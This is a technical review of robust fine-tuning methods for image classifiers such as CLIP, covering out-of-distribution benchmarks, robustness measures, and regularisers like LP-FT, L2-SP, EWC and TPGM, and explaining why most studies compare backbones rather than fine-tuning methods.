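# Comparing robust fine-tuning methods, and not only backbones, on out-of-distribution benchmarks

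## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and what a robustness benchmark measures

Fine-tuning adapts a neural network to a particular task. One group trains the network on a large, general dataset, a stage called pre-training. Another group, often with much less data and computing power, then continues the training on examples of its own task. This usually makes the network more accurate on data that resemble those examples, but it can also make it less accurate on data for the same task that look different, such as sketches instead of photographs. Such a difference in the data is called a distribution shift, and robustness benchmarks measure how much accuracy a model keeps under one. Robust fine-tuning methods try to prevent this loss of accuracy.

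A model's score on an out-of-distribution benchmark depends on both its backbone and the method used to fine-tune it. Large robustness studies have mostly compared backbones. Comparisons of fine-tuning methods under equal conditions are rarer.

### Backbone and head

An image classifier has two parts, and one can write it as

f(x) = h(g(x)).

The backbone g turns an image x into a list of numbers, called features, and the head h turns those features into one score per class. The head is usually a single linear layer with one column of weights per class. To score a class, the model multiplies each feature by the matching weight in that class's column and adds up the products. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

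Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to lower a loss on labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy. The model converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes the two most common variants. Plain fine-tuning, which the paper calls end-to-end, can change every weight in g and h. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the head. Changing g alters the features of every image the model processes, including kinds of image absent from the fine-tuning data.

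### Two kinds of accuracy, and the usual test sets

Suppose a park authority has automatic cameras at fifty sites and fine-tunes a model on their pictures to name the animal in each one. Accuracy on held-out pictures from the same cameras is in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The authority then puts up cameras at ten new sites, where the model has to name the same species against different vegetation and in different light. Accuracy on these new pictures is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

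In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned this case into a benchmark with 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras. It is one of ten datasets in the collection. Another tests tumour detection on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. On all ten, models with standard training did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution.

Most work on robust fine-tuning uses ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers fine-tune on these photographs, use ImageNet's own test set as the ID test, and measure OOD accuracy on some of the sets below. The image counts for ImageNet-R, -A, -Sketch and ObjectNet are from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

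- ImageNet-V2 is a new test set whose makers closely followed ImageNet's original collection process.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, toys and embroidery, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50, an older standard network, misclassified them.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white drawings that cover all 1,000 classes.
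- ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur or simulated fog.
- ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses and settings; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet.
- WILDS is the collection of ten real-world datasets just described.
- DomainNet has images of 345 object classes in six styles, including photographs, paintings and clip art, so one can fine-tune on one style and test on another.

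A low score on these sets means little if the labels are wrong. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore concentrated on natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial accuracy gap. Humans are about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on the original test set. The number of classes also affects scores, since choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. For ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues compared each model's score with its own ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes, but many published tables list the ImageNet-A score beside the full ImageNet score.

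### How CLIP classifies without fine-tuning

Much of this research starts from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Its image encoder and text encoder map pictures and sentences into the same feature space. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, raises the cosine similarity (how closely two feature vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones.

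The resulting model can rank candidate captions for a picture, so it can also classify pictures. To do this, one inserts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the image encoder turns the picture into another, and the model predicts the class whose sentence vector is closest to the picture's vector. In the terms used above, the image encoder is the backbone and the text encoder supplies the weights of the head. Such a model is called zero-shot because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

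The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for the crane that is a bird and the crane that is a machine, and the bare class name doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the photo template instead of bare names, and a further 3.5 by combining 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of ImageNet's labelled images.

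"In-distribution" is an awkward term for a zero-shot model, which was never trained on the ImageNet training set. Wortsman and colleagues therefore write of a reference distribution and shifted distributions instead. The usual labels do no harm if readers remember that they describe the test data relative to the fine-tuning data, not the pre-training data. CLIP's pre-training collection was so large and varied that it may have included many sketches and paintings.

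### What plain fine-tuning does to accuracy

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, fine-tuned several CLIP models on ImageNet for ten passes through the data. The table shows their results for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer that splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the difference in percentage points.

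| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Mean of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.33 | 61.91 | 77.70 | 49.93 | 48.22 | 59.44 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.27 | 70.60 | 66.03 | 36.08 | 45.68 | 54.60 |
| Change | +12.94 | +8.69 | −11.67 | −13.85 | −2.54 | −4.84 |

(Yuan and colleagues print 54.10 as the mean after fine-tuning, but their four columns average 54.60.)

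Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 13 points on ImageNet and by about two thirds as much on ImageNet-V2. The model got worse on the other three sets, losing more than a quarter of its correct answers on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 is the exception because it was collected in a similar way to ImageNet. The model seems to have learned partly about ImageNet's kind of photograph and only partly about the objects.

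Radford and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this when they fitted only a new linear head to CLIP's frozen features. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and again improved on ImageNet-V2, but it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Training the head alone can therefore cause some of the damage. Plain fine-tuning also changes the backbone substantially. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's image features before and after plain fine-tuning and found a similarity of 0.40, on a measure that equals 1 when two sets of features have the same geometry apart from rotation and overall scale.

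The size of the drop is less certain than its existence. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ImageNet accuracy for a plainly fine-tuned ViT-B/16, 81.3%, but a mean of 59.1% over the same four shifts, barely below the zero-shot mean of 59.5%. The score on ImageNet-Sketch rises slightly. Morelli and colleagues reprint this row, so the two papers provide only one measurement. By contrast, the figures in *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) average 54.5%, very close to those of Yuan and colleagues.

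None of these papers explains the gap of about five points. Training settings are a plausible cause. Kim and colleagues used batches of 512 images, while Yuan and colleagues used batches of 256, and Wortsman and colleagues found that even small changes in such settings can alter robustness substantially. Plain fine-tuning involves several choices, and a new method will look better when compared with a badly chosen version of it.

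Fine-tuning does not always lower OOD accuracy, because a zero-shot model that performs poorly on a task has little robustness to lose. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues on the camera-trap data in WILDS, plain fine-tuning raised ViT-B/16's accuracy in identifying animals at new sites from 15.23% zero-shot to 64.13%.

### Relative and effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced two measures that later work has widely adopted. Relative robustness is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention brings about. If f is the model before the intervention and f′ the model after it, then

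τ = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f).

In the table above, the relative robustness of plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-R is 66.03 − 77.70 = −11.67 points. The measure depends on which model is the baseline. A new method with a mean of 57% over the four shifts would be 2.4 points better than plain fine-tuning and 2.4 points worse than the zero-shot model, and a paper could truthfully report either comparison.

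Effective robustness takes ID accuracy into account. A model that is better at the task in general will tend to do better on shifted data as well, and one may want to know whether it does better than that. The definition is

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β(a) is the OOD accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with ID accuracy a. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 ImageNet models that had received no special treatment for robustness. They put both accuracies on a logit scale, log(a / (1 − a)), and fitted a straight line.

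Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Taori and colleagues imagine one model with 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy and another with 90% and 76%. To complete the example, suppose that ordinary models with 80% ID accuracy reach 68% on the shifted data and those with 90% reach 79%. The first model then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points and the second 76 − 79 = −3. If fine-tuning had turned the first model into the second, the relative robustness would be 76 − 75 = +1 point. The fine-tuned model would get slightly more of the shifted images right, but fewer than expected from its ID accuracy.

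A model can also have positive effective robustness but be less accurate on shifted data than an untreated model. Taori and colleagues tested models on small changes between neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist tampered images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, meaning they lost less accuracy than expected between the easy and the hard frames. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on the hard frames than untreated models. Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful intervention should score above zero on both measures.

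### Natural shift and adversarial perturbation

"Robust fine-tuning" can also mean fine-tuning a model to resist adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker calculates from the model's gradients to cause an error. Natural distribution shift involves unaltered images from a different source, and methods that help with it may not help against an attacker.

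Chopra and colleagues tested robustness to both distribution shift and adversarial attacks on ViT-B/16, with attacks that could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. A method that averages the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights had a mean accuracy of 66.6% on ImageNet-V2, -R and -Sketch, compared with 62.6% for zero-shot CLIP, but it classified no images correctly under attack. TeCoA, which trains on attacked images, had 31.2% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images but a mean of 47.2% on the same three unattacked sets. Their own method, GRACE, is designed for both kinds of robustness and reached 32.4% on attacked ImageNet images and a mean of 63.1% on the three unattacked sets.

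Names in this area are easy to confuse. The 2026 paper *Finetune Like You Pretrain* is about adversarial attacks, while Goyal and colleagues used almost the same title in 2023 for a well-known method against natural shift. The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but its photographs are unmodified and most papers count it as a natural shift. Chopra and colleagues leave it out of their OOD mean, so that mean can't be compared with the four-set mean in the table above. ImageNet-C is synthetic but involves no attacker. It is a poor substitute for natural test sets, since Taori and colleagues found across 204 models that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

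### The two choices behind every score

An OOD score reflects both the backbone and the fine-tuning method. Backbones differ in architecture, size and pre-training data. Methods differ in the loss, any penalty added to it, which weights may change, and any averaging of weights afterwards. The 54.60% in the table comes from training all the weights of one backbone, CLIP's ViT-B/16, with cross-entropy. A study can vary either the backbone or the method while keeping the other fixed, or vary both if it has enough computing power.

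## Why most robustness studies compare backbones

Most large robustness studies varied the backbone rather than the fine-tuning method. Researchers give several reasons for this: training takes a lot of compute, early results made training techniques look unimportant, and practitioners want to know which model to download. Another possible reason is that some methods work only with certain backbones, though this is mostly inferred from how the methods work.

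### Running a checkpoint is cheaper than training a model

A researcher can evaluate a public checkpoint, a file with a trained model's weights, without further training if the model already sorts images into the right classes. Comparing 50 such checkpoints on 8 test sets takes 50 × 8 = 400 evaluations, each a single pass through a test set. To compare fine-tuning methods, the researcher has to train the models first. With 10 methods, 5 backbones, 20 hyperparameter settings and 3 random seeds, that takes 10 × 5 × 20 × 3 = 3,000 training runs. Tuning with one seed and repeating only the best setting for each method and backbone with two more seeds would still take 1,100 runs.

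*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) used 127,000 GPU hours for just over 1,500 training runs, or about 85 hours each. At that average, 3,000 runs would take about 250,000 GPU hours. This estimate is rough because the study's runs included object detection and segmentation as well as classification.

The supply of checkpoints can limit which methods a study compares. Taori and colleagues built their testbed from existing ImageNet models and left out distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among distributions close to the training data, because they knew of no ImageNet checkpoint that used it. Compute also limits comparisons between methods. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares its method with rivals designed for full training. Full training required too much compute for large models, so the experiments used each rival's training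 objective in a fine-tuning procedure instead.

But limited compute is only part of the explanation, because some groups did train thousands of models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used more than 3,000 models, many of them on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 networks, each on a single GPU. They varied the architecture, dataset, data augmentation and training-set size, but compared only two ways of fine-tuning.

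### Early results pointed to data rather than training techniques

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture, and 30 trained on much more data. For the standard models, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 (r² is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for), and the r² on ObjectNet was 0.95. The interventions rarely raised a model above the fitted line. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had extra training data, and even their effective robustness, meaning their accuracy above the line, was only about 1 to 2 points. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23.

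Training techniques did better in their results on ImageNet-R. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 and had a relative robustness of +5.7. Extra data helped more, by up to 29.1 points, though not in every case.

Miller and colleagues widened the search to more datasets and model types. They plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches values near 0% and 100% much as a logit scale does.

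| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps (WILDS), ImageNet pre-training | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (WILDS), no pre-training | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing the regularisation, the optimiser, the training time or the amount of data moved models along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, but not off it. The pattern did not hold for tumour detection at a new hospital, where models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

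CLIP was far above these lines on several ImageNet shifts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on these photographs with the captions and another with only class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP.

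In another experiment, Fang and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on 15 million Flickr images without any text and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average out of distribution. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images with their captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. They concluded that the choice of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

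Later researchers cited such findings when they chose what to study. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave the results of Miller and Fang as part of their reason for focusing on pre-training data in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. Wenzel and colleagues called for more research on architectures because earlier work had found that algorithms designed to generalise to new domains made little difference.

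### What the early testbeds left out

These findings do not show that the fine-tuning method is unimportant, because none of the three studies tested a regulariser that keeps a web-scale model close to its pre-trained state during fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues published in 2020, before CLIP existed, and the interventions they list are adversarial training, augmentation and changes of architecture. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models but tried CLIP only zero-shot and with linear probing. They also restricted their conjecture about the lines to ordinary training on the ID data. The five causes that Fang and colleagues examined all concern CLIP's training or prompting.

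Such a regulariser also differs in purpose. It is meant to preserve the robustness that CLIP already has, whereas augmentation is meant to give an ImageNet model robustness that it lacks. A technique could therefore prevent the losses that plain fine-tuning causes on sets such as ImageNet-R, even if it did nothing for a model trained only on ImageNet.

When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on camera-trap pictures, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy depended on the weight decay, a setting that controls how strongly training shrinks the weights towards zero. So at least one fine-tuning setting could move models off a shared line.

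The linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy also turned out to be less general than it had seemed. Wenzel and colleagues examined 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found a clear positive linear relation in only some of them. In other pairs, models with almost the same ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, all models failed on the OOD data, or the two accuracies had no visible relation. They never found OOD accuracy systematically falling as ID accuracy rose. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that this can happen when the data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features.

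### Practitioners ask which model to download

Someone who builds an image classifier usually starts from one of many public checkpoints. Goldblum and colleagues designed their study to help with this choice. They compared backbones with different architectures, pre-training algorithms and pre-training data, testing them both fine-tuned end to end and frozen. The best backbone for OOD classification was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network trained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. SwinV2-Base, a transformer, came second and a CLIP ViT-Base third.

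This ranking helps readers choose a model, but it does not show why some models do better than others. Goldblum and colleagues point out that public checkpoints were trained on different datasets and tuned to different degrees during pre-training. Supervised models did well largely because larger training sets were available for them. On pre-training sets of similar size, self-supervised and image-text models classified better than supervised ones, both in and out of distribution.

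The fine-tuning method was a small part of Wenzel and colleagues' design. They took nine architectures pre-trained on ImageNet and trained either all the weights or only the head. Training all the weights was better on most tasks with the full fine-tuning datasets, but with ten examples per class, training only the head was better on 40% of tasks. They also compared architectures, and average OOD error ranged from 36.4% for DeiT, a vision transformer, to 44.3% for DenseNet169, an older convolutional network. They warned against reading much into such differences, because each model was pre-trained with its own optimiser, augmentation and sometimes data. Fine-tuning all the models in the same way does not remove these differences in pre-training.

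Ramanujan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by doing the pre-training themselves. They pre-trained standard networks on altered versions of ImageNet and on other datasets, then fine-tuned them on camera-trap pictures with a standard recipe. The amount of pre-training data mattered most. Even 25,000 images clearly improved effective robustness over no pre-training, though 5,000 gave almost no gain. The subject of the images hardly mattered. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet's objects were as robust as those pre-trained on its animals, although the task was to name animals.

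In their preliminary test of CLIP, fine-tuned models that had been pre-trained on up to 400 million images lay on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet. CLIP's data may offer no extra robustness for camera traps, or fine-tuning may have removed it. Because the test held the fine-tuning recipe fixed, one would have to vary the method to find out which explanation is right.

### Some methods fit only some backbones

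Even with unlimited computing power, a study could not test every method on every backbone, because some methods need parts or abilities that some backbones lack. A method that fine-tunes with CLIP's own contrastive loss needs a text encoder, which a ConvNeXt trained on class labels does not have. Some adapters (small sets of new weights added to a frozen network) go into a transformer's attention layers, which a ResNet-50 lacks. Averaging a fine-tuned classifier with a zero-shot one requires a model that can classify without fine-tuning.

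In the related field of test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts to unlabelled test images, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares methods on several CLIP backbones and notes that one method, CALIP, supports only vision transformers. It seems likely that similar incompatibilities discouraged the organisers of large backbone studies, which mix transformers with convolutional networks, from including robust fine-tuning methods. However, the studies discussed above give cost and earlier findings as their reasons, not compatibility.

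### Papers on new methods leave the opposite gap

Papers that propose a fine-tuning method usually compare it with several others on very few backbones. The main experiments in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, the 2026 paper on adversarial attacks, use only CLIP's ViT-B/32, and the stated reason is that earlier work did the same. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) tests its regulariser for CLIP fine-tuning on ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. Morelli and colleagues tested the larger ViT-L/14 and SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, but put the results in an appendix.

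If everyone fine-tunes the same backbone on ImageNet, researchers can copy competing models' scores from earlier papers instead of training those models again. This saves money, but it makes researchers more likely to choose the same backbone for each new paper.

*Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) covers a wider range of model sizes, from 151 million to 987 million parameters, but all its models are of the CLIP type, and the main text reports on only two. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) goes outside the CLIP family and compares seven fine-tuning methods, including full fine-tuning, linear probing and several kinds of adapter. It uses one backbone, a ViT-Base pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. OOD accuracy closely followed ID accuracy in that study, but this may not hold for a backbone that starts out more robust.

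Results from a single backbone can mislead because a method that helps one backbone can hurt another. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, the ranking of methods on ImageNet-A is mostly stable across four CLIP backbones, but BATCLIP raised accuracy from 29.5% to 31.6% with ViT-B/32 and lowered it from 28.3% to 12.2% with ResNet-101.

### One recipe for every backbone can be unfair

The organisers' choice of fine-tuning recipe can decide which backbone wins, even though using the same recipe for all of them looks like the fairest way to compare them. Suppose backbone A works best with a learning rate of 0.00001 and backbone B with 0.0001. At the lower rate, A gets 60% out of distribution and B gets 54%. At the higher rate, A gets 51% and B gets 61%. If each backbone uses its own best rate, B wins by one point.

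Real backbones differ in this way. Goldblum and colleagues found that vision transformers gained much more from end-to-end fine-tuning than convolutional networks did, while convolutional networks excelled with a frozen backbone. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a similar reversal for resistance to image damage and adversarial attacks. Ordinary supervised pre-training gave the best results when there was enough computing power for fine-tuning, but backbones pre-trained on attacked images were clearly better when resources were tight.

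The larger studies took some precautions with hyperparameters. Goldblum and colleagues searched the same number of settings for each backbone. Wenzel and colleagues chose four combinations of learning rate and training length after a wide search, making sure that these covered the best models for each architecture, but all their networks used the same optimiser and batch size and kept the learning rate constant during training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned its configurations and criticises earlier benchmarks of adversarial robustness for using a single combination of hyperparameters throughout.

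### What studies from 2025 and 2026 vary

Recent studies still compare backbones. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on gradually stronger changes, such as added snow or a cartoon style. One of its comparisons varies the pre-training data and objective while keeping the architecture fixed at ViT-B. More labelled data improved robustness, and self-supervised pre-training followed by fine-tuning improved it further. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) aims to help researchers choose a pre-trained model that withstands attacks, using small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits).

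Other recent work varies both the backbone and the fine-tuning method. ImageNet-RIB, the benchmark in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), allows comparisons of methods and of pre-training datasets. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* combines 40 backbones, 2 losses and 3 fine-tuning protocols on 6 datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. However, both losses are forms of adversarial training, and all the test shifts are synthetic. Adversarial training takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning because each step must first construct an attack on every image. The largest backbones have about 90 million parameters.

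A much smaller experiment separates the two effects more clearly. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the recognition of human activities from radar signals. It combines each of two small vision transformers, one with supervised ImageNet pre-training and one with DINOv3's self-supervised pre-training, with each of two adapter recipes. The first recipe, LoRA, trains small matrices added to the frozen weights and is applied only to the attention layers. The second, PiSSA, initialises such matrices from the main components of the pre-trained weights and is applied to all layers. The table gives mean accuracy over three seeds, in percent.

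| Shift and recipe | Supervised backbone | DINOv3 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| New orientation, LoRA | 75.83 | 80.49 |
| New orientation, PiSSA | 81.19 | 83.56 |
| New dataset, LoRA | 57.31 | 65.54 |
| New dataset, PiSSA | 58.15 | 66.92 |

On the new dataset, changing the pre-training added 8.5 points on average, while changing the recipe added only 1.1. On the new orientation, the pre-training added 3.5 points and the recipe 4.2. The two recipes differ both in how the adapters are initialized and in which layers have them, so it is unclear which difference produced the gain. The comparison used only two backbones of one size, and radar data instead of photographs, so it is weak evidence about CLIP on ImageNet. Still, a study that varied only the backbone or only the recipe would have missed the larger effect on one of the two tests.

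## What the main robust fine-tuning methods do

Plain fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights θ₀ and changes them to lower the task loss L(θ), without limiting how far they move from θ₀. Robust fine-tuning methods limit this movement or reverse part of it afterwards. Some train only a few weights, or train them in stages. Others penalise changes in the weights, features or outputs. Still others keep using the pre-training loss or average the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights.

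Many of these methods minimise

L(θ) + λR(θ),

where R measures how far the model has moved from its pre-trained state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is plain fine-tuning, and with a very large λ the model hardly changes.

### Training fewer weights, or training in stages

Linear probing takes little compute because the backbone never changes, so one can compute each image's features once and store them. The setting to tune is usually the strength of an ordinary penalty on the head's weights. The drawback is that the model can't adapt its features to the task.

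LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the change in a layer's weight matrix W₀ to the product of two small matrices. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, write the layer's output as

h = W₀x + W_up W_down x.

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, W_up has m rows and r columns, and W_down has r rows and n columns. The rank r controls how flexible the change is. For a 768 × 768 layer and r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%. LoRA limits the rank of the change but not its size, since even a rank-1 change can be large.

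LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) trains the head first and then all the weights. A new task usually needs a new head, which most people start from random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains that training all the weights at once from that point changes the backbone in the early steps to suit a head that is still wrong.

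Their analysis uses a simple linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, in which the matrix B is the backbone and the vector v is the head. With squared loss, the gradient with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX,

where each row of X is a training input and Y holds the correct outputs. Take a direction u at right angles to all the training inputs. Then Xu = 0, so training never changes Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the features in other directions as they were. The new head has to fit the changed features, and it may not suit the unchanged ones.

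Suppose, for example, that inputs have two coordinates and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pre-trained backbone computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, so the ideal head multiplies it by v = 2. In all the training data, x₂ = 0. Linear probing learns v = 2 from these data, so its predictions are also correct for inputs where x₂ is not 0.

Now fine-tune both parts, starting from v = 0. Training can change v and the backbone's coefficient on x₁, which we can call b, but not its coefficient on x₂. With very small steps, v² − b² stays constant, and training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b ≈ 1.60. The model now computes

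1.25(1.60x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

The model makes no errors on the training data, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early would not help, because the coefficient on x₂ equals v, which only rises from 0 to 1.25 during training.

LP-FT avoids the problem in this example. Linear probing sets v = 2, which brings the training loss to zero, so the fine-tuning stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect pre-trained features, LP-FT keeps the OOD error at zero throughout, while fine-tuning from a random head does not. They note that linear probing alone would also succeed in that case. They could not derive a similar guarantee for imperfect features, the case that matters in practice. In real networks, however, they found that LP-FT changed the features 10 to 100 times less than plain fine-tuning.

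The extra probing stage takes little compute, and the learning rate and length of the second stage control how far the model moves from its pretrained weights. With CLIP, one can skip probing and start from the head provided by the text encoder. Wortsman and colleagues did this, and plain fine-tuning still reduced accuracy on several shifted test sets, so a poorly initialized head is not the only cause of the drop.

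### Limiting the distance between weights

Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, even though a pre-trained model has a better reference point. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling them towards their starting point (SP) instead. Their penalty, L2-SP, is

(λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

for the backbone, with ordinary weight decay for a new head. It needs a stored copy of θ₀ but adds less than 1% to the computation in a training step of a ResNet-101.

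L2-SP does not hold all weights back equally. If the task loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum θ*, one can look separately at each direction in which the loss has its own curvature h. In that direction the penalised solution is

h/(h + λ) · θ* + λ/(h + λ) · θ₀.

The weights move almost all the way to θ* in steep directions, where h is much larger than λ, but stay near θ₀ in flat directions, where moving would reduce the task loss only slightly.

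Papers implement L2-SP differently, so two L2-SP baselines with the same λ can behave differently. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) omits the factor of ½, which doubles the penalty for a given λ. Tian, Huang and Kira apply the pull towards the pretrained weights after each step of the Adam optimiser instead of through the loss, and note that this isn't exactly the original formula.

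Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a weight for importance. Its penalty is

(λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²,

where Fⱼ is the Fisher information of weight j. To estimate it, one runs the pre-trained model on its original task and averages the squared derivative of the log-probability of each class with respect to θⱼ, weighting the classes by the probabilities that the model gives them. Fⱼ is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the model's predictions. EWC was designed for learning several tasks in sequence. It is awkward for models such as CLIP because the estimate calls for pre-training data, which, as Mukhoti and colleagues note, are often inaccessible.

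Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that such penalties amount to a small interpolation at every training step. With learning rate η, the update for weight j is

θⱼ ← (1 − ηλFⱼ)θⱼ + ηλFⱼθ₀ⱼ − η ∂L/∂θⱼ.

If ηλFⱼ = 0.2, each step first moves the weight 20% of the way back to its old value and then applies the task gradient. If the product exceeds 1, the weight overshoots its old value and training can diverge. In a network with 1.2 million weights, five weights above this limit were enough to make EWC unstable. Capping the product at 1 can avoid the problem, but tuning λ over a wide range is likely to produce some failed runs.

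#### Projection: TPGM and FTP

A projection sets a hard limit on the distance. If an update takes a layer more than γ away from its pre-trained weights, the projection moves it back along a straight line:

θ ← θ₀ + min(1, γ/‖θ − θ₀‖) · (θ − θ₀).

The layer's weights can move freely within the radius γ. The radius is hard to choose because layers may need different radii. A ViT-Base has 154 groups of weights, so even two candidate radii per group would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations.

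Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, learn the radii during training. Their method, TPGM, alternates between taking an ordinary step on the training data and, with the weights frozen, adjusting the radii by gradient descent to lower the projected model's loss on validation data. The radii start close to zero and grow where letting the weights move further lowers the validation loss. This adds a second training loop and uses the validation data for more than choosing hyperparameters.

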